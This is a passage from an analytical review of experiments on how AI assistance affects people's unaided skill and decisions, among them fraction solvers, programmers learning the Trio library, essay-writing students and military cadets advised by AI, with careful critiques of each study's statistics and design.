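Researchers have withdrawn a chatbot from randomly chosen people in the middle of a task, but a comparable trial of endoscopists would have to last months. Researchers could first record detection rates and withdrawal times at many hospitals during three months of unaided work. They would then randomly assign half of the hospitals to use AI in every colonoscopy for six months, while the others continued without it. Randomly assigning whole hospitals is feasible. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) supplied AI devices to randomly selected hospitals for US veterans.

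After six months everyone would work unaided again. A winter dip or a suspended screening programme would affect both groups, so it would cancel out when the researchers compared the change in each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the Polish fall, they would need about 1,700 unaided colonoscopies from each group before the six months and another 1,700 afterwards. In practice they would need more, because one doctor's results tend to resemble each other.

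That would show whether AI lowers unaided performance, but not why. To find out, the researchers could also show every doctor the same recorded colonoscopies before and after the six months. The researchers would already know where the adenomas were. In each session, they would pay the doctors for every adenoma found in a random half of the recordings. If the AI group did worse only on the unpaid recordings, reduced effort would be a more likely explanation than lost skill. The recordings would test only whether doctors can recognise an adenoma on a screen, so the researchers would still need the withdrawal times to see whether doctors had begun to examine real patients more quickly.

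The hospitals should then stay without AI for several more months while researchers track results each week to see whether any gap closes within days or narrows gradually over a hundred or more examinations. It might narrow gradually if a skill were returning with practice.

Budzyń and colleagues called for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in a random order. These trials would need fewer doctors because each doctor's results with AI are compared with her own results without it. But if AI causes a lasting loss of skill, doctors who use it first will carry that loss into their unaided period. A crossover trial works best if the effect wears off quickly, and nobody yet knows whether it does.

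## Arithmetic and reading after ten minutes with a chatbot

People who practised fractions or reading questions with a chatbot for about ten minutes did worse once it was removed than people who had practised alone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) reported this from three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They chose at random who used the chatbot, so differences between the groups are easier to interpret than the change at the Polish clinics.

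In the first experiment, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, from one-step sums such as 3/5 + 1/4 to three-step problems. The AI group could use GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone tried the same three test problems unaided. The instructions had mentioned that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. Participants could skip any problem, and those who answered incorrectly saw the correct solution.

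The second experiment repeated the first with some corrections. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. Participants read two short texts that disagreed and chose which of four replies one author would make to the other. They answered five of these questions for practice and three as a test.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: controls | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: controls |
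|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment (p = 0.24). The test had three problems, so a gap of six percentage points means one extra failed problem for every five or six people.

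### How the first experiment lost its weakest controls

Liu and colleagues wanted to analyse only people who could do basic fractions, so they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. But people in the AI group could use the AI to solve these problems, so they could pass even if they couldn't add two fractions. Liu and colleagues also excluded people who failed a simple attention check. Together, the exclusions left 185 of the 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of the 163 controls.

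The exclusions could account for the whole 17-point gap. If the excluded people would have solved none of the test problems, putting them back gives both groups an average of about 55%. That assumption is extreme, because some of them may have been good at fractions and failed only the attention check. But even if they would have solved one problem in five, the gap shrinks to about four points.

The researchers acknowledged the flaw and designed the second experiment to remove it. Everyone first did three one-step problems without AI, and the researchers excluded anyone who got all three wrong or failed the attention check. This removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the controls. The controls also got a sidebar with worked solutions to the three problems they had just done. It was removed before the test, so both groups saw something disappear from the screen.

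In the second experiment, the effect shrank by more than half, from 0.45 to 0.20 in Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between two groups by the typical spread of individual scores. The controls did about as well as in the first experiment, while the AI group's average rose from 57% to 71%. We would expect this if the first filter had left weak participants mostly in the AI group, although chance may also have contributed. When Liu and colleagues looked only at people who had solved all three of the early problems, the AI group still did worse, with 78% against 85%. The second experiment's overall gap of six points is the more reliable result.

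It has a smaller flaw of its own. The researchers urged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, but encouraged the AI group to use the AI however they liked, including for answers. A typical control participant may therefore have started the test with a pen in hand and a page of working, while someone who had been copying answers had neither. This difference could account for part of a six-point gap.

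The reading experiment also used an early question to screen participants, and its result held up when the researchers dropped the two lowest scorers in the AI group. But the experiment was small, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from *d* = 0.11 to 0.73.

### People who asked for answers

After the second experiment, the AI group reported how they had mainly used the assistant. Their answers broadly matched the chat records. Of the 37 people who said they hadn't used it, 31 had never sent it a message.

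| | People | Solved in test | Change from first three problems | Skipped in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for answers | 189 | 65% | −11 points | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | +5 points | 5% |
| Did not use the AI | 37 | 89% | +11 points | 7% |
| Controls | 277 | 77% | +1 point | 7% |

Participants chose for themselves how to use the AI, so this table doesn't establish that asking for answers does harm and asking for hints does not. The people who ignored the AI practised alone, as the controls did, but scored 12 points higher. The AI can hardly have caused this, since they didn't use it. More likely, people who turn down answers tend to be better at fractions or more conscientious. The control group contains such people too, but it also contains people who would have asked for answers, and they lower its average.

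The same selection would make the people who asked for answers look worse than the controls even if the AI had no effect on them. Liu and colleagues note that the groups did not differ significantly on the first three problems. But three easy problems are a rough test of skill, and an even less reliable test of how hard someone will work on difficult problems. The researchers accept that the differences between the groups are not necessarily causal, but later write that they show how reliance on AI harms persistence.

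The random assignment gives us a better estimate. If the sidebar made no difference to people who didn't use it, the six-point loss across the whole AI group came from the 88% who did, an average of about seven points for them. If asking for hints did no harm either, the loss among those who asked for answers was about ten points. The harm may well be concentrated in that group, but this depends on hints being harmless, which the experiment did not test.

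The fall of 11 points from the early problems to the test is also less alarming than it looks, because the test was harder. Each early problem took one step, while two of the three test problems took more. The controls' scores stayed level on the harder test, which suggests that practice had made them better.

### Missed practice, less effort or a lost skill

The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* reported that such use can "measurably erode problem-solving skills". Erosion would mean skill decay, which is the least likely explanation, because these adults had learned fractions at school, probably decades earlier, and an ability that has lasted that long doesn't fade in ten minutes.

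A better explanation is that the controls had more practice. They had just worked through eleven or twelve problems by hand, while many people in the AI group had copied answers. In both fraction experiments, the first test problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, repeated a practice problem. Someone who had worked it out a few minutes earlier had an advantage over someone who had pasted in the result. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that comparison groups also change through practice.

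Like Volz's experiment on flight planning, these experiments had no group that did nothing in the meantime, so they can't show whether using the AI was any worse than not practising. Liu and colleagues write that, at a minimum, their results suggest AI displaces practice. Their evidence supports this claim better than the stronger one in their paper's title.

The AI group may also have made less effort. The researchers counted skipped problems as wrong, so giving up accounts for some of the difference in solve rates. On the problems people attempted, the AI groups got 71%, 79% and 83% right in the three experiments, and the controls got 83%, 83% and 90%, assuming skipped problems also counted as wrong on the reading test. This reduces the gaps from 17, 6 and 13 percentage points to about 12, 4 and 7. Lower effort doesn't necessarily explain all of that reduction, because people probably skipped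 the problems they were least likely to solve.

Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence independent of ability, because wrong answers carried no penalty. But someone who doesn't know how to divide fractions has a good reason to skip even without a penalty. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so skipping was also the quickest way to earn the fee. The controls had the same incentive, but they had been doing the work themselves all along, while many of the others had just got used to finishing a problem in seconds. Liu and colleagues suggest that this changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, so unaided work feels harder, but they did not measure this. Because they tested people immediately, they also can't tell whether the feeling lasts for a month or wears off after a few problems.

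Lower effort explains the reading result more convincingly than the fractions result. Five short passages won't teach an adult to read, though they may show her what kind of answer the questions call for. The AI group skipped one reading question in twelve, while the controls skipped almost none. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time. The fractions gap probably comes from both missed practice and lower effort, but these data don't show how much each contributed.

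### A similar experiment without a clear loss

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, also had people practise fractions with or without a chatbot and then take an unaided test. Those who had used an ordinary chatbot solved 62% of the test problems, and those who had practised alone solved 65%, which was not a significant difference. But with 283 people in this comparison, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 5, so they neither rule out nor confirm a loss of six points.

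There are reasons to expect a smaller loss here. The chatbot gave only guidance unless participants explicitly asked for the full answer, and fewer than 40% ever did, whereas 61% in Liu's second experiment used the AI mainly to get answers. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask put people off. They also told participants beforehand that the test would measure what they could do unaided, which gave them a reason to practise. Participants with the chatbot reported about as much mental effort during the test as the controls (7.8 and 7.6 on a nine-point scale), so there is no sign that they had stopped trying.

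Some participants got feedback after each problem on how they had used the chatbot and what this meant for their own practice. They asked for fewer full answers and did somewhat better in the test, though only about as well as people who had practised alone. Another group earned fewer points for a correct answer the more help they asked for. They used the chatbot less but didn't do better in the test. The points were not worth any money, so this result is only weak evidence of what people would do if they were paid to learn.

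Prior use of AI does not always lower unaided scores. In another randomised experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), less educated participants who had used an AI assistant did better on a follow-up exercise without it than less educated participants who had not. Prior use had no significant effect among the more educated. The paper describes this as short-run performance, not lasting skill.

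### Logic puzzles with pay for correct answers

In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), participants had a reason to keep trying, because each puzzle they solved increased their bonus. They had to put six objects in order from a set of clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for twenty minutes with or without AI help, and then alone again. The AI was simulated and always right. Participants could ask it for help once per puzzle, which reduced their score by a fifth of a point if they solved the puzzle. It revealed the position of one object to one group and the positions of three to another.

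Most of the 132 people analysed got better. The median score rose from 1.89 correctly placed objects per minute in the first phase to 3.35 in the last. The puzzles were new to them, so any harm from the AI would mainly be a failure to learn, as it would be for a programmer learning an unfamiliar library.

People who could see three positions did about as well in the last phase as people who had no AI. Those who could see only one did worse, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.08). If missed practice were the whole explanation, we would expect the opposite, because revealing half of the solution leaves less to work out than revealing a sixth. Wu and colleagues suggest that the smaller hint interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. With fewer than fifty people in each group, the difference may also be due to chance.

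They found a larger difference when they compared people by how often they had asked for help. The 24 heaviest users later placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly on average and took 116 seconds per puzzle. Non-users with similar scores in the first phase placed 4.99 correctly in 78 seconds. Light users did no worse than the non-users they were compared with. But these people chose how much help to ask for, as Liu's participants did. Somebody who got stuck or bored halfway through would have asked for more help and also done worse at the end, even if the help did no harm.

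A follow-up, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), dealt with this problem by randomly varying how many points people lost for asking the AI for help. Each request revealed one position and took away either 0.10 or 0.18 points, and a third group had no AI. The 43 people who lost 0.10 points per request asked for help about twice as often as the 39 who lost 0.18, but the numbers varied so much between people that even this difference was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard.

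In the last phase, without AI, all three groups were equally accurate. But the people who had been given cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had practised alone and 87 for those given expensive help. The last phase was timed and people were paid for each puzzle they solved, so those who worked slowly earned less. Low effort is therefore a less plausible explanation here than for Liu's participants, who were paid the same whether they tried or not. People who had done less of the reasoning themselves may have been less practised at it, and made up for this by taking longer.

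## Programmers and students learning with an AI assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers write two short programs with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Developers who had an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without one averaged 67%.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, ran the study, but the assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program starts a slow job, such as fetching a record, and does other things while it waits. The first program had to print a line every second while other parts of the code ran. The second had to fetch records and handle missing ones.

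Shen and Tamkin chose at random which 26 developers got the assistant. It had access to a developer's code and could write the whole solution on request. Both groups got written instructions with examples and could search the web. They had up to 35 minutes and knew that a quiz would follow, but were instructed to work as fast as they could. Each developer received $150 regardless of how well they did.

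In two pilot studies on another recruitment platform, about 35% and 25% of the control group, who were supposed to work without AI, used it anyway, so the researchers changed platforms and checked screen recordings.

### What the 17% means

Anthropic reports in its summary that the AI group scored "17% lower", meaning 17 percentage points (50% against 67%), which is a relative fall of about 25%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.

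The effect size was *d* = 0.74 (p = 0.010), but with 26 people in each group the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3. The control group may also have known slightly more about asynchronous programming beforehand, since six of its members got full marks on a short pretest, compared with three in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin adjusted for how quickly people finished a warm-up exercise, which barely changed the result, but they don't report adjusting for pretest scores.

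The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the control group about 25, not a significant difference (p = 0.39). The averages probably understate how much the assistant helped, because four people in the control group ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with the assistant finished it. Some developers also spent up to 11 minutes in total on their messages to the assistant.

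### Errors and the ability to check code

The quiz tested concepts, code reading (working out what code does) and debugging (finding out why it fails). The AI group did worse on all three, with the largest gap in debugging and the smallest in code reading. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, and the quiz had only 14 questions, so a different set of questions could easily change the order of the gaps.

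The researchers suggest that the control group learned from its mistakes. The median developer in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Some of these errors involved concepts that the quiz tested. For example, a programmer who calls an asynchronous function has to put "await" in front of it. If she forgets, the function doesn't run and Python prints a warning. Working out what the warning means teaches her how these functions behave, whereas a developer whose assistant always includes "await" may never find out what it is for. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary how many errors people ran into.

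Someone who later has to check an AI's work must be able to read the code to know what it does and find the cause when it goes wrong. A program with a missing "await" can look fine and keep running although one of its steps never happens. A reviewer who has never dealt with that mistake may not notice it. If she asks the AI to check its own code, her approval adds little. Bainbridge had the same concern about plant operators who would have to supervise a process they had never run by hand.

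However, nobody in the experiment reviewed AI-written code, so we don't know how many more bugs the AI group would have missed. Reviewers at work can also look things up, which the quiz did not allow.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the developers with the assistant into six patterns.

| What they did | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
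| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Kept asking the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, and the other twelve about 33%. This difference does not show that asking for explanations protects learning, because the developers chose how to use the assistant, as Liu's and Wu's participants did, and the researchers devised the categories after watching them. The paper's abstract comes close to claiming that it does when it describes three of the patterns as preserving learning outcomes, but Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison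 does not establish a causal link. The groups are also tiny. If one of the two people in the top row had scored 50%, that pattern's average would have been much lower.

The patterns may just reflect how well people already understood asynchronous programming. If the better programmers tended to ask for explanations, we should compare them with the better half of the control group. Judging by the spread of scores, that half would have averaged around 80%, so the AI may have lowered the scores of even the people who seemed to use it well.

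Asking for an explanation also doesn't fully explain why some developers scored higher, because 21 of the 25 whose use the researchers could see did so at least once. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it.

A trial in Turkish high schools by Bastani and colleagues (2025) gives better evidence that the kind of help matters, because the researchers chose which kind each student got. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such studies, reports that an ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised students' scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their scores on a later unaided exam by 17%. The 17% is a relative fall, equal to about five percentage points. Students whose tutor gave hints and withheld the answers did about as well on the exam as students with no AI. The review notes that the trial did not directly observe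 how students thought, so it is still an inference that the hints worked by making them do more of the reasoning.

### An essay experiment with gains a week later

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that students who could use AI learned slightly more than those who could not. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. A random half could use any AI tool and had a GPT-4o account open. The others could use only ordinary sources such as Wikipedia. About 70% of the students allowed to use AI did so.

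Everyone then took a five-question test without help. A week later, 204 of the students came back to answer ten new questions and write another essay on the same topic, all without help. The results first appeared in July 2026 as IZA Discussion Paper 18792, and in October Contractor and Reyes published a revised analysis of the same experiment. The table gives the effect of being allowed to use AI, with essay quality in standard deviations.

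| | July | October |
|---|---|---|
| Test straight afterwards | +6.7 points | +7.2 points |
| Test a week later | +5.1 points | +3.9 points |
| Quality of first essay, AI allowed | +0.17 | +0.34 |
| Quality of second essay, unaided | +0.20 | +0.24 |

The gain a week later is modest, at 3.9 percentage points, or less than half a question on a ten-question test, though this average includes students who had access to the AI and didn't use it. The immediate gain is less reliable than the later one. In the July analysis, about 5% of the control group broke the rules, for instance by using forbidden sources during a test, and the rate was nearly 13 points higher among students with AI. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for up to a third of the immediate gain.

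The essay results depend more on the analysis. In July, neither essay showed a statistically significant improvement in overall quality, but the unaided essays improved significantly in style and in relevance to the question. In October, the largest improvements were in style and the use of evidence, so better style is the most secure of these findings.

Contractor and Reyes also compared students by how they had used AI. In the July analysis, students who had it write for them did 0.54 standard deviations better than the control group on the first essay, but no better on an unaided essay a week later. Students who used it mainly for explanations gained almost nothing on the first essay and were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the second, but this second difference was not significant.

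The students who had AI write for them lost an advantage, but their test scores were, if anything, above the control group's in both sessions. Students chose how to use the AI, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between the developers' six patterns. It also depends heavily on how the researchers sorted the chat records. In July they classed 32% of the AI users as having the AI do the work and 8% as mixing this with explanations. By October these figures were 9% (only about seven students) and 27%.

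### Why one group learned less and the other learned more

The two tasks probably explain much of the difference. A developer learns Trio largely by writing code and fixing it, and the quiz tested what she would have learned that way. If the assistant writes the code, she loses that practice. A student learns about carbon capture mainly by reading, which she can still do if the AI drafts her essay. Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI reported spending about five percentage points less of their time on writing and four points more on reading and searching. The extra reading and searching came to only about a minute and a half, so the AI's explanations probably helped too.

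The developers also had less reason to learn than the students. They had to hurry and got no reward for quiz marks. Those who handed everything to the assistant finished in under 20 minutes and could have spent the remaining 15 studying Trio. One developer said afterwards that they had wanted to understand the library better but felt there wasn't time. The students were told that their main task was to learn, and correct answers earned them tickets in a cash lottery. Both groups of students spent about the same total time on the assignment. Contractor and Reyes warn that students working at home might use AI to finish sooner and learn less overall.

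How people used AI explains less than we might expect. In both experiments, roughly four in five AI users asked for explanations. But about two thirds of the developers had the assistant write code, while about two fifths of the students who used AI had it draft text.

Delayed testing does not seem to explain the difference. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) gave 55 computer science students three C programming exercises, with either ChatGPT or a web search. The ChatGPT group did better on the exercises (89% against 69%) but remembered less about them, both immediately afterwards (41% against 53%) and two days later (39% against 52%). Wu and colleagues likewise found, in their second puzzle experiment, that people later did worse alone than their performance with AI would suggest.

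Bergh and colleagues' test measured something narrower than programming ability. Some questions concerned details of the code that students had just submitted, and the ChatGPT group regarded only 45% of that code as their own, compared with 81% in the other group. People remember code better if they wrote it. The students also answered the same ten questions in both tests, so the first may have helped them with the second.

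Using AI while learning to program does not always reduce how much students learn. Contractor and Reyes's July paper describes an experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) with 69 beginners aged 10 to 17. Those who had an AI code generator did about as well as those without one on an immediate unaided test, and perhaps slightly better a week later. In an experiment by Bassner and colleagues (2026), university students who used ChatGPT for a programming exercise learned about as much as those who had no AI.

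Contractor and Reyes calculated an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations across 13 such experiments and their own. They included only studies of students, so the average excludes the developers who learned Trio. It also combines results from ordinary chatbots with results from tutors that researchers designed for teaching, and it provides little evidence about what happens when people use a chatbot to get a job done quickly.

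An experimenter could test these explanations by repeating the Trio study with two changes. Some developers would have to spend the full 35 minutes on the library, and some would earn money for each correct quiz answer. If the gap disappeared when developers had time and a reason to learn, it would be due more to hurrying than to the assistant. A second quiz a week later would show whether any remaining gap lasts.

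### Failing to learn is not forgetting

The Trio experiment is evidence that developers using AI failed to learn a new skill. Shen and Tamkin write of an "erosion" of understanding and debugging skills, but the developers had no earlier knowledge of Trio to lose. Anthropic calls them mostly junior, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The researchers did not measure whether an hour with the assistant made them worse at the Python they already knew, and it would be surprising if it had. The students in the essay experiment were also new to their topics, so neither study shows experts losing what they knew. The essay experiment does show that people can use AI and still learn.

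How much the failure matters depends on what the developers do next. Someone who learned little about Trio in one afternoon may learn it on her next project, when a program breaks and she has to find out why. If an assistant fixes that program too, she may never learn it. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses from newer coding tools that involve the programmer less, but they tested only a chat assistant, for an hour.

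## Soldiers deciding whether to attack with AI advice

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) reported that cadets playing drone operators changed their decisions in morally difficult situations depending on the AI that advised them. The cadets had to weigh the value of killing enemies against the risk to civilians, and reasonable officers could disagree about the answer. Because such advice can't be tested the way a programmer tests code by running it, an aid can influence the decision without anyone being able to prove that it caused an error.

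### Aggressive and conservative advice

The cadets learned whether enemies were present and how great the risk of harm to civilians or civilian property was, then decided whether to attack. Some of the situations were morally challenging. The experiment had three blocks, one without AI, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI. In the morally challenging situations, the AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions.

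We can't call this a commission error, because nothing showed the advice to be wrong. But a cadet who attacks when one AI recommends attacking, and holds fire when another recommends holding fire with the same civilians at risk, is basing the decision partly on the advice.

A soldier may still have good reason to listen to an AI's advice. If she believes the AI has more information about the battlefield than she does, its advice is evidence, and the decision may be so close that a little evidence changes it. In a later experiment by the same team, participants attacked in 60% of the dilemmas, compared with 96% of the situations that clearly called for an attack and 2% of those that clearly did not. So many of the dilemmas were probably close calls, and advice that changes a close decision does less moral harm than advice that leads someone to bomb a street with no enemy in it.

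Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) found that a robot adviser's recommendation moved some US cadets away from their first choice. When the robot later recommended giving priority to protecting civilians, most of these cadets shifted again, often back to their first choice. They justified their choices by citing consequences, duties of protection, personal values and trust in their teammate. Perhaps they were undecided and each recommendation reminded them of something they cared about. Or they may have followed the robot and found reasons afterwards, like the pilots who "remembered" signs of an engine fire that had never appeared. Their explanations would probably look much the same in both cases.

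### A slightly weaker feeling of responsibility

The Belgian cadets also reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one. Salatino, Prével and colleagues measured their sense of agency too, which is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. Researchers can ask people about this directly or infer it from behaviour, often by having them estimate the time between pressing a button and its effect. People tend to judge the interval shorter when they feel they caused the effect.

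In this experiment, the indirect measure was higher in morally challenging situations than in easier ones, while stated responsibility was lower with either AI than without one. These results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. They suggest that a person's rating of her own responsibility reflects only part of what she feels when she presses the button.

The follow-up experiment by Salatino and colleagues added time pressure and reports exact figures for stated responsibility. Thirty-six cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels again played drone operators. Some trials were dilemmas, in which an attack would kill enemies but put civilians or infrastructure at high risk, while holding fire could cost the lives of allied troops. Other trials had a clear right answer. Participants had 15 seconds to decide in half of the blocks and 4 seconds in the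 rest. They worked both with and without an AI, which gave its recommendation after they had read the scenario. After deciding, they saw a picture of a good or bad outcome and rated how responsible they felt for the decision, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

The average rating was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 2 to 10 points. The effect is probably real, but it is only about 3% of the scale, and participants with the AI still rated themselves well towards the "fully responsible" end. Time pressure also lowered the rating, from 73.3 to 70.8, and by slightly more in the dilemmas.

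The lower ratings with AI are consistent with moral buffering, in which people feel less responsible for an outcome because a machine stands between them and the act. But the ratings could also be accurate, since a person who acts on advice has partly shared the decision, and having only four seconds to decide leaves less time to think. Neither experiment included a human adviser for comparison, and one might have lowered the ratings just as much.

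An article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes the worry behind this research, that soldiers who can blame a machine for their mistakes will take less care to avoid them. The pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more, which gives the worry some support. But a soldier who feels solely responsible for every death may suffer lasting psychological harm, so the highest possible rating of felt responsibility isn't obviously the best.

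The time-pressure experiment gives no evidence that the lower ratings went with worse decisions. Carelessness should have led to mistakes in the trials with a clear answer, such as attacking when no enemy was present or holding fire when there was no reason to. Participants got nearly all of these trials right, so even twice as many mistakes could have been hard to detect. The researchers could still check whether the participants whose ratings fell most with the AI also agreed with it most often.

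### Why the attack rate can hide obedience

Salatino and colleagues predicted that time pressure would make people rely too much on the AI, but they did not show this. For the percentage of attacks, they reported only a difference between dilemmas and clear-cut situations, with no effect of the AI or of time pressure. In their discussion, they nevertheless treat the lower responsibility ratings under time pressure as support for the idea that haste leads to overreliance, although those ratings don't measure whether anyone followed the advice.

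The attack rate doesn't measure it well either. Suppose an operator working alone would attack in dilemmas 1 to 6 and hold fire in dilemmas 7 to 10. An AI recommends attacking in dilemmas 1, 2 and 7 to 10. If she follows it every time, her attack rate stays at 60%, but she changes eight of her ten decisions. The paper does not describe what the AI recommended or how often, so we can't tell whether something like this happened in Brussels.

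The earlier experiment avoided the problem by using an aggressive AI and a conservative one. If each leans consistently in one direction, people who follow their advice will attack more often with the aggressive AI, so the influence can be measured from attack rates. This probably explains much of why only the earlier experiment found an influence on decisions. Sample size may also have contributed. The published statistics imply that the analysis of attacks included only about 28 of the 36 participants, while the analysis of responsibility included 34, and the paper does not explain the difference.

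A better measure would be how often participants agreed with the advice, compared with how often they made the same choice without it. Better still, the experimenters could record a decision before and after each recommendation, as Rosbach and colleagues did with pathologists. This would show how often a recommendation changed a participant's decision about whether to attack, though it would not give a negative consultation rate, because nobody can mark the first decision as correct.

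### A rifle and an oddly shaped camera

The Belgian AI recommended a decision. A simpler kind of aid only labels what is on the screen, for example as a vehicle or a person, and leaves the decision to the operator. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether such labels change a decision to shoot.

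Trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner posted 500 metres from a checkpoint to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched video clips of about 20 seconds and fired by clicking a mouse. In one series, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin and produced a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman walked past and produced a gun or a phone. Each clip carried a correct label, a wrong label or no label, and the labels imitated the output of a commercial system. Each trainee saw twelve clips, six from each series.

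In the first round, with 54 cadets, the labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the clips were too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred them and tested 27 other cadets. The labels again made no significant difference.

| Share of decisions that were correct | Clear clips | Blurred clips |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| No label | 78.2% | 66.7% |
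| Wrong label | 75.9% | 72.2% |

(The paper presents these as figures for the rifle-and-camera clips alone, but they average to the overall rates of 77.6% and 69.4%, so they seem to cover both series.)

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that some of the ethical worry about battlefield vision AI is premature and that some of the optimism may be unfounded too. Their samples are too small to firmly support either conclusion. If each kind of label accounted for a third of the decisions, there were 216 decisions per kind in the first round and 108 in the second. By a rough calculation from those numbers, correct labels could have made cadets about ten percentage points more accurate than wrong labels in either round without the experiment detecting it. In an army that makes thousands of these decisions, a difference of that size would affect many people.

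The results are imprecise. For blurred clips of someone in uniform with a rifle, the researchers' statistical model estimates that cadets made the right decision 87% of the time with a wrong label and 70% with no label. Wrong labels are unlikely to help that much, so the difference is probably mostly chance. If chance can produce a 17-point difference, the experiment could also miss a real one.

The labels were also right only half the time. In a choice between two objects, such a label provides no information, so it is reasonable for a cadet to ignore it and not a sign of algorithm aversion. Many participants reported that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. The students in the flight simulator, whose aid was usually right, followed most of its wrong instructions. A vision system that is nearly always right might therefore mislead gunners in a way that these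 labels could not. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest setting the accuracy at 80% in future experiments, which would be a better test.

They also infer from the cadets' reports after each clip that cadets relied on the labels somewhat more when the picture was poor. The cadets said that 34% of the wrong labels had a negative effect on their decisions when the pictures were clear, and 45% when the pictures were blurred. But in the blurred clips, the cadets made slightly more correct decisions with wrong labels than with correct ones, so they may have meant that the wrong labels annoyed or confused them, not that the labels changed their minds.

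### Whether the cadets hesitated to shoot

According to the paper, the cadets were reluctant to shoot. In the clear clips, they were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire, but only 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. In the blurred clips, the figures were 86.0% and 62.8%.

This reading is wrong because the chart that gives these percentages groups decisions by what the cadets did, not by what they should have done. So 68.9% is the share of shots that were justified, and in the remaining 31% the cadet shot someone holding a camera or a phone. Together with the overall accuracy, the figures imply that cadets shot too readily, firing in about 68% of the clear clips and 71% of the blurred ones when only about half of the clips showed a weapon.

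The paper's model of the rifle-and-camera clips supports the same conclusion. These are its estimates for a wrongly labeled person in military clothing.

| | Clear clips | Blurred clips |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle: cadet shoots (correct) | 94% | 87% |
| Camera: cadet holds fire (correct) | 32% | 20% |
| Camera: cadet shoots (wrong) | 68% | 80% |

The cadets made most of their mistakes with the camera, which suggests that they were not reluctant to shoot, since reluctance would have led mainly to failures to shoot when there was a rifle. This matters outside the laboratory because an officer who wrongly believed that her gunners hesitated might train them to fire sooner.

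Most of the mistakes came from one object, an unusually shaped camera. The researchers chose it because soldiers do meet unfamiliar things, and they think its shape probably explains the errors. In the clips with a gun or a phone, the cadets were right about 94% of the time when the picture was clear and 90% when it was blurred. The cadets remained confident when they were wrong, which suggests that most of those who shot the person with the camera believed they saw a rifle.

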